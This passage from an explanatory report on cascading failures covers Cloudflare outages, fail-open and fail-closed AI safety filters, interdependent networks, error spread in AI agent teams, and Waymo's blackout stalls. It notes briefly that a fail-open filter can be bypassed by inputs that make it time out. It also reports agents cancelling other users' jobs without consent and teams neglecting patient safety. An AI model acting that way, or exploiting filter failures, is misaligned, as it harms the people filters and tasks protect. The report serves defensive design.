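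Some of Cloudflare's support systems made the outage worse. Its debugging tools automatically added information to each error report, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the network. After engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts, many of them retries, overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30.

### What "Fail Small" changed

On 5 December 2025 a second faulty change disrupted 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a repair programme called "Fail Small". Both outages had begun when an urgent update to a security product reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare was already releasing new software in stages, but not new configuration files.

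Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the programme was complete. Most configuration changes now go to a small part of the network first, and the system reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a proxy cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old file is available, the product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and the bot detector now fails open.

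Cloudflare also created backup routes to 18 important internal services, because its own security products had locked some engineers out of the tools they needed. More than 200 people practised using these routes in April 2026. A new rule bans the programming shortcut behind the November crash, and AI code reviewers flag violations.

Failing stale suits a bot detector because a slightly old feature file should still catch most bots. Releasing changes in stages is more of a compromise because a new defence takes longer to reach everyone. Cloudflare wrote in its November post-mortem that sending out the feature file rapidly was critical, but a month later it wrote that near-instant changes were rarely necessary. These statements are compatible if the stages take minutes, but a longer rollout would give attackers more time.

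Most of the evidence that the programme works comes from Cloudflare, which says the November error would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Cloudflare (2026) also describes an outage on 20 February, while the work was still under way, involving the system that manages customers' own internet addresses. The programme aimed to replace risky manual steps in that system.

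### When an AI safety filter stops responding

A safety filter on a language model does a similar job to Cloudflare's bot detector, and the rest of the service waits for its result. If the filter crashes, takes too long or returns something the service cannot read, the service can either fail open, with the model answering unfiltered, or fail closed, with the answer blocked. The developer has to decide which in advance.

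Failing open mainly endangers the people the filter protects, such as the target of a fraud that the model helps to plan. These people usually have no say in how the filter fails and may never learn that it was down. Failing closed cuts off users with harmless requests. This is a nuisance for someone drafting an email, but it could be serious for a clinic that relies on the model in its daily work.

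A rough calculation helps to compare the two. Let q be the share of requests that would lead to a harmful reply without the filter, H the average harm from such a reply, and B the average cost of refusing a harmless request. Failing open costs qH per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − q)B. Failing closed is therefore better when

H / B > (1 − q) / q

If one request in 100,000 would lead to a harmful reply, failing closed makes sense when a harmful reply does at least about 100,000 times as much damage as an unnecessary refusal. Safety training lowers that rate, because the model refuses some harmful requests even without the filter.

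But q may change during an outage. If attackers notice that the filter is down and send a hundred times as many harmful requests, the threshold falls to about 1,000. If the service fails open, an attacker who finds an input that makes the filter time out can also use it to get past the filter. If the service fails closed, the same attacker could stop it for everyone with an input that crashes a shared filter. Developers can limit both dangers by isolating requests from one another and refusing any request that repeatedly crashes the filter, even if the service otherwise fails open.

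The right choice also depends on what the filter guards against.

| Purpose of the filter | Defensible response to a failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing help with biological weapons | Fail closed | A single harmful answer could contribute to many deaths |
| Checking an agent's payments and deletions | Block those actions but let the agent keep reading and drafting | Some actions cannot be undone |
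| Catching replies that encourage self-harm | Show a fixed message with crisis contacts | Both an unfiltered reply and no reply could hurt someone in distress |
| Removing rude language from private drafts | Fail open and tell the user | The user can correct the draft |

Failing closed on biological weapons is difficult because, without the filter, the service may not know which requests concern biology. A crude substitute, such as a word list, could hold back suspicious requests and let the rest through. It would block many legitimate biology questions and miss some disguised ones, so it suits only a short outage. Blocking an agent's action is safe only if its task can be left unfinished at that point. An agent stopped after moving half of a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so the service should confirm that the filter is working before such a job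 begins.

In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI, its service for businesses, described a content filter that failed open. If the filter was down or too slow, a request would go through unfiltered, and the response would include an error message about the failure. A customer with more at stake could check for the message and discard the reply, so that its own application failed closed. This is a reasonable division of responsibility, but it protects only customers who know about the message and write the check.

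Cloudflare's practice of failing stale would also work for some AI filters. A developer can keep the previous version of a filter running and return to it when an update breaks the new one. Similarly, the 2018 version of the NATS software would have handled the flight plan that stopped its successor. Keeping the old version doesn't help if it runs on the same machines as the new one and those machines fail.

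Developers who run several filters also have to decide how to count one that stops responding. Suppose a service blocks a request when two of three filters flag it, and one filter fails to respond. If the service counts the missing response as a flag, either of the remaining filters can block a request alone. With the error rates in the earlier table, false alarms would rise from about 0.1 to 4 per cent. If it counts the missing response as approval, both remaining filters must flag a request to block it, and missed harmful requests would rise from 0.03 to 2 per cent. A developer may make this choice unintentionally through a default value in the code, as Cloudflare did with its bot score of zero.

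Failing closed can also spread a failure. Users and agents whose requests fail tend to try again, and if those retries go to other servers, the filters there may slow down and time out as well. Each server would be protecting its own users while adding to the load on the rest, much as the Spanish plants raised the voltage for their neighbours. To prevent this, a service can limit retries, space them at random intervals and turn away excess requests before they reach the filter. Developers can test these measures by switching the filter off while the system is under heavy load.

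## How failures cross interdependent systems and teams of AI agents

A failure can also cross from one system into another that depends on it. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. AI agents that divide a task also depend on one another, because each works from what the others pass on.

### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models the extreme case, in which every node of one network needs a particular node of the other. Suppose each power station supplies one computer, and that computer controls the station. A node works only while its partner works and it belongs to its own network's main cluster, the largest group of nodes still linked together.

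1. Several power stations fail, and the computers they supply lose power.
2. These failures cut other stations off from the main cluster of the grid. Those stations stop too, along with their computers.
3. The lost computers had linked others to the main cluster of the communication network. The computers now cut off stop working, and their stations shut down.
4. The loss of these stations splits the grid further, and the next round begins.

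The outcome depends on how well connected the nodes are. Let k be the average number of links a node has within its own network, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and μ the share still working when the cascade ends. For a single large network with random links,

μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))

The bracket is the probability that at least one of a node's links leads to the main cluster. In a coupled pair, the node and its partner each need such a link, which squares the bracket:

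μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))²

When μ is small, the bracket is roughly kμ. A single network can therefore sustain a small cluster as long as pk is greater than 1, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as p falls to 1/k. In the pair, the right-hand side is about pk²μ², which shrinks faster than μ. A small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the pair collapses suddenly once p drops below about 2.4554/k.

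With an average of four links per node, the thresholds are 0.25 for the single network and 0.61 for the pair, so the single network keeps a main cluster until three-quarters of its nodes have failed, while the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. If the initial loss is just below 39 per cent, about 31 per cent of the pair's nodes would still be working when the cascade ends. The table shows the equations' results when 40 per cent of the nodes fail at the start.

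| Stage | Nodes still working |
|---|---|
| Initial failure | 60% |
| The grid splits | 53% |
| The communication network splits | 43% |
| The grid splits again | 39% |
| The communication network splits again | 36% |
| End of the cascade | Almost none |

A single network would have stopped at 53 per cent.

Giving some nodes their own backup supply makes the pair of networks much sturdier. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues reviewed this and related work, much of it their own, in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010). The next table combines their examples with the two formulas, for networks with an average of 2.5 links per node.

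| Nodes that depend on the other network | Initial loss that causes collapse | Type of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 2% | Sudden |
| 70% in one network, 60% in the other | About 25% | Sudden |
| 20% in one network, 75% in the other | About 40% | Gradual |
| None | 60% | Gradual |

### What a map of connections leaves out

Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with the blackout that struck Italy on 28 September 2003. They ran a simulation on a map of the Italian networks, assigning each server to the nearest power station. In the simulation, the failure of one station spreads back and forth between the networks until more than half of the system is down. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that the communication failures reported in 2003 hampered the restoration of power. This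 prolonged the blackout, but it does not show that the communication failures made it spread.

When a power line or station fails, electricity reroutes along every parallel path at once, so the next overload may be hundreds of miles away rather than nearby. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, removed up to ten nodes at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach on a map of the grid's connections with the size of the blackout in a simulation that approximated the laws of electricity. The correlation was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of the generators on the map led to very large blackouts in the simulation.

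The maps did get some general trends right, such as that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures. Hines and colleagues compared the maps with simulated blackouts, not real ones. Their simulation is more believable than the maps because it includes the physics, but the study doesn't measure how well the simulation predicts real blackouts.

A connection can also help stop a cascade. Korkali and colleagues simulated a Polish grid of 2,383 nodes with a communication network of nearly the same layout. They disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random and varied the share of stations connected to the communication network. Every simulated minute, a control centre collected readings from the stations it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines.

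| Version | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Computers have reliable backup power and keep working | Fewer severe blackouts |
| Intermediate | A computer may fail if its area loses power, but its station keeps running | Fewer severe blackouts |
| Vulnerable | The failure of either partner takes down the other | More severe blackouts |

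Buldyrev and colleagues' model resembles the vulnerable version. Connections have no benefit in it, so adding them can only do harm. Real grids are closer to the intermediate version, because most control equipment has batteries and a station doesn't stop when it loses contact. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) supports having a moderate number of connections between similar networks. A few connections let an overloaded network pass some of its load to a neighbour, but too many expose it to the neighbour's overloads.

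In Korkali and colleagues' study, the control centre had accurate readings and always chose the best response. Even with these advantages, a controller that acts once a minute would have been too slow to stop the Iberian blackout, in which the grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large trip. A false reading could also have led such a controller to disconnect the wrong customers. False information is a greater danger among AI agents because their messages are often wrong.

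### How an error becomes an accepted fact

In the experiments of *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Alice has permission only to view certain files, but somebody wrongly remarks that she is probably an administrator. If one agent includes this claim in a correctly formatted report to another, a format check will not catch the error. Running several copies of the second agent will not help either, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes, because every copy receives the same report. NATS's backup had the same weakness because it received the flight plan that had stopped the primary.

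The second agent then uses the claim as a premise and may repeat it to others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how repetition makes an agent more likely to adopt an error. In a simple case where each mention persuades the agent with probability a, the probability that n mentions persuade it is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If one mention has a 20 per cent chance of persuading the agent (a = 0.2), three mentions have a 49 per cent chance. All three may come from the same remark, in which case the agent has counted one source as three.

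Next, an agent stores the claim. Memory systems condense conversations to save space, and the summary can drop both the word "probably" and the source. Later agents then read the claim as fact and cannot trace it. One safeguard is to require confirmation before a claim enters shared memory, but *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that falsehoods could pass tests of agreement, consistency and source authority. Even an exact copy of the original claim could count as a second source.

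Finally, Alice asks for access, and an agent finds the stored statement and approves her request. In *Manufactured Confidence*, agents responded to how confidently the claim was worded rather than to its source. In all five models tested, a single wrong memory carried through every later step. This can happen without an attacker if a stored remark goes out of date and no one records the correction.

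Correcting an agent in conversation may leave the error in its memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing the memory stopped more of the later errors than repairing the conversation, and that repairing both stopped nearly all of them. Agents that learn from experience are harder to repair. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe agents that derive a rule from past work, act on it, and derive new rules from the results, so an error can return even after someone deletes the original record. They propose storing only what agents did and what happened, and working out new guidance for each task. This gave the highest overall success rate of the memory designs they tested and used the fewest model calls on average.

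### Team structure and error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of structure, model and task. It covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent.

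| Structure | How the agents combine their work | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No combination needed | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | The system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate until they reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
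| Hybrid | A lead agent checks, and members also exchange messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra computing work came from coordination failures, not how many times more wrong answers the independent teams gave. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the number of tasks teams failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the number single agents failed. Based on the average success rates in the table, independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and the other teams between 0.98 and 1.03 times as often. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other aspects of coordination, such as efficiency.

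The independent teams had no way to correct errors because nobody voted on or compared their answers. A lead agent caught some kinds of mistake. Centralised teams left out needed information they already had in 8 per cent of cases, compared with about 16 to 25 per cent for agents working alone.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Centralised teams did 81 per cent better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent, because each step depended on the one before and messages between agents used up the token budget. That budget averaged only 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per trial, and the newest models tested dated from 2025. Current teams with far larger budgets may lose less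 to coordination.

### Teams with a faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) deliberately introduced faults, either by rewriting an agent's instructions to make it unreliable or by inserting errors into its messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams and 23.7 per cent in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. Hierarchical teams probably did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question and can notice that one is wrong. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the order of the three structures is more useful than the percentages.

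The extra answers help only if they are based on sound information. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), an extra branch helped teams cope when a message failed after that branch had received the evidence it needed. When the fault was in the earlier request for evidence, the extra branch changed the success rate by no more than half a percentage point.

An agent that combines other agents' work can also lose a correct answer. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that an agent merging several branches of work tends to drop a constraint that only a minority of them contain. If one branch reports that a customer is allergic to nuts and three don't mention it, the final menu may contain nuts. Depending on the model, team structure explained between 7 and 40 per cent of the variation in whether information survived several handoffs.

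Newer models still struggle when their teammates are unreliable in different ways at once. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), six models were between 5.8 and 45.2 per cent accurate under these conditions, although some handled a single kind of fault almost perfectly. Testing a team against one fault at a time may therefore overstate its reliability.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also behave less safely when every agent does its own job well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

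One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

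With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

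Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied in the 1960s among groups of witnesses to emergencies. Often, a programmer assigned one module either never ran the whole program on patient data or saw it miss sick patients and left the problem to someone else. Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, but here no agent was assigned to make the whole program safe.

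To test this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. Team structure did cause the gap, since the researchers assigned it at random, but they cannot be sure that the behaviours explain it, because they did not assign those. In the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

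The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both specification and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

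The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. It did not make agents test more, but probably made each of them more cautious. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either.

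A higher score is not always better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case but far exceed the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their target, and the combined remedy usually came close to it or exceeded it. Having a lead could make one agent clearly responsible for safety, but the lead ran on the same model as the programmers and could not correct errors that all of them shared.

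### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared a team of separate agents with one coordinator acting for everybody. The teams generally did worse than the coordinator, but for different reasons in each setting.

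In one setting, up to 16 AI agents acting as researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while the team achieved 30 per cent, or 7 per cent if its members could not communicate. Larger teams often did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a lead agent told to rank jobs by value.

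OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value, so scoring only group performance would have rewarded it.

In the clinic setting, agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, Opus 5's team often missed the deadline, though in 80 per cent of the missed cases at least one agent held every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5's teams did better without direct messages, succeeding 81.0 per cent of the time compared with 69.5 per cent with them, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent, when agents had clearer instructions to act on information, book the patient the same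 day and finish the booking before ending the call.

Personal assistants arranging a group meal or trip failed partly because they acted too soon. A special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of runs, but the agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. When failed attempts were rerun with Opus 5, 45.5 per cent succeeded without any change, and 47.4 per cent succeeded when only a lead agent could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 per cent. In Perrow's terms, this check loosened the coupling between the agents by adding a pause. A lead helped the researchers share their budget because that task needed someone to set priorities, but a lead that hasn't read the messages is no better at placing an order than any other agent.

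### From simulated teams to deployed ones

We cannot tell from the two 2026 studies of teams how often deployed teams fail, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting goals or scarce resources, and such conflicts may be rarer in ordinary work. Paliskara and colleagues also used language models to help write the scenarios and to judge whether agents had consented or made things up, and did not check those judgements against people's. But software scored the main outcomes directly from records of what the agents did.

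Deployment could also be harder than the simulations. Each simulated run starts fresh, whereas a deployed agent may carry an error in its memory for months. The remedies also assume that someone controls the whole team. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but no one can do so when customers' agents from several companies use the same booking system. The system's owner would then have to provide the safeguard, such as the check for unread messages or limits on what each agent may do.

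Operators could measure how errors spread in their own systems. *From Spark to Fire* planted a traceable error in the first agent's instructions and recorded what share of the other agents adopted it. An operator could do the same with a harmless false fact in a test copy of a deployed team, then remove the fact and see whether it comes back.

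## People as the fallback

Many AI deployments rely on a person as the last safeguard. A remote worker advises a robotaxi that cannot determine whether to go, a driver takes back control of the car, or a doctor examines a patient without the usual software. This works only if there are enough people to handle all the cases that arise at once, each has time to understand the problem and act, and they can still do the job without the machine.

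### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

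Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. The assistant sends advice rather than steering, and the car waits at the junction until the advice arrives. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, said the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But requests for confirmation came in "a concentrated spike", and staff fell behind.

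Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above usual and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and reopened most of it the next day.

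The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and kept them as the fleet grew. Requests for help usually come at different times, so a small team can serve many cars. The blackout caused hundreds of cars to need help from the same team in the same hour. This is a common-cause failure like those that disable backup pumps, except that it exhausted people's attention.

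Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo cars' stops in junctions and traffic lanes looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is only partly right, because Waymo had also designed the cars to wait where they stood. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith uses these stops as an example of why the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard.

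### Where the accounts differ

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. The table compares Waymo's filing with what city officials said at the hearing, as reported by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) and The Voice of San Francisco.

| | Waymo | City officials |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled cars | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more; 829 cars in the area | More than 1,500 stalled robotaxis |
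| Cars that somebody had to retrieve | Fewer than 4 per cent of the stops | At least 63 |
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | "Almost immediately" |
| Effect on emergency services | First responders moved two cars | At least three cars got in the way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking crews on their way to two fires |

The city's first figure cannot be right if only 829 cars entered the area. It seems to count every stop as a separate car, although one car could stop several times. Waymo's figure includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many cars were waiting for staff. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one, and Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic. The two sides agree on retrievals, since 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593.

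Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret at a meeting with the commission on 9 January. The company released the count of stops three weeks later.

The surge also overwhelmed a second human fallback, the telephone line police and firefighters use to reach Waymo. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached the company's executives almost immediately, but a city cannot rely on its mayor's intervention to get junctions cleared.

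Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). If Waymo had the same number of assistants then, there would have been at least 35 cars for each one.

### How a queue outgrows its staff

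Waymo has not published its request rates, but an invented example shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. Suppose a company normally receives 15 requests a minute and has enough staff to answer 30. If a blackout raises the rate to 50, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. At 30 answers a minute, a new request will then wait 20 minutes.

If requests arrive at rate λ, staff answer them at rate μ, and the surge has lasted t minutes, then

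requests waiting = (λ − μ)t

delay for a new request = (λ − μ)t / μ

The delay also outlasts the surge. Suppose the company suspends its service and requests fall to 10 a minute. Staff then reduce the queue by 20 requests a minute, and clearing it takes as long as the surge lasted.

| Company suspends service after | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
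| 5 minutes | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 1,100 | 37 minutes | 55 minutes |

The last row uses the time between Waymo's surge and its suspension. In a real fleet the queue would probably grow more slowly, because a car already waiting sends no new request. But it may block other cars, which then need help too.

If no car should wait longer than w minutes, the queue must stay below μw. For a two-minute limit, that is 60 requests, and the queue in the example passes 60 after three minutes. A manager who first has to notice the problem and call a meeting will take longer than that, so the company needs an automatic alarm and must decide in advance what to do when it sounds.

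Answering 50 requests a minute would take two-thirds more staff, most of them idle on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars sent half as many requests during a blackout, 25 would arrive each minute and no lasting queue would form.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Suppose one request in twenty comes from a car that is blocking an emergency vehicle. Those requests would amount to only 2.5 a minute, so staff could answer them almost immediately by taking them first, and the other cars would wait about 22 minutes instead of 20. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are often inadequate, which can add to the delays caused by the staff shortage. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. In such a jam, advice to the car at the back is useless until the car at the front has moved.

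### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars with this information no longer need to send requests about dark signals. The company also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. In the formula, the alert shortens t and the regional marking lowers λ.

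The regional marking removes a human check in the conditions Waymo had designed that check for. Whether this is safe depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to go. The check mainly added delay if they almost never did, but if they stopped even a few cars from pulling out in front of traffic, the new software has to be able to do the same.

These changes mostly prepare Waymo for another blackout, but the next large jam had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars again clogged the streets. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that some ran out of battery in the traffic. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*,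 2026). If those reports are correct, another human fallback failed that night. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of emergency crews' way (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

### Air France 447 and the time to take over

Having enough staff doesn't help if the machine hands over control too late. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

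The aircraft had three airspeed probes, all of the same type, and ice crystals blocked them at the same time. With no reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

One co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and the continuous stall warning began about 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall, including the captain, who returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. The warning misled them because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less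 than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying almost level, and the co-pilots could have kept it flying by holding its attitude and engine power roughly steady. Crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, but these co-pilots had never trained for unreliable speed readings at cruising height. The automation had flown the easy part of the flight, then returned control at night, near storms, with faulty instruments and less protection than usual. The co-pilots had less than a minute to work out what was wrong before the aircraft stalled.

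Such delays vary widely among drivers. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car, with no emergency and no deadline. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading a magazine, and the slowest took almost 26. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26. A system that allows only the median time would give half of drivers too little time to take over.

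Drivers who take back the wheel may also not regain full control immediately. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but made worse decisions.

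Volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, so real delays may be longer. The safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash got 0.2 seconds' warning, which was too short to act on, however alert the driver was at that moment.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why people tend to lose the skill they need to take over from a machine. The paper was about factories and power plants, but its argument applies to any machine with a human backup.

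Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to program. Usually these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge showed that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Experiments since the 1940s have found that even motivated observers lose concentration after about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. And if a computer makes decisions because it is faster and can process more information than a person, a person cannot check each decision as it is made.

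Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation takes that practice away. Manual skills decline without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. Because the machine usually fails when conditions are abnormal, this person needs to be more skilled than an ordinary operator.

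The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills it gained by doing the job by hand. Their successors will not have those skills, so a human fallback that works today can weaken as staff retire.

A 2014 study by Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues partly supports her. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots mostly flew well by hand, even those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Air France 447's crew needed those mental skills at least as much as hand-flying.

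### The colonoscopy study

The most direct test of whether AI has this effect comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226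 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

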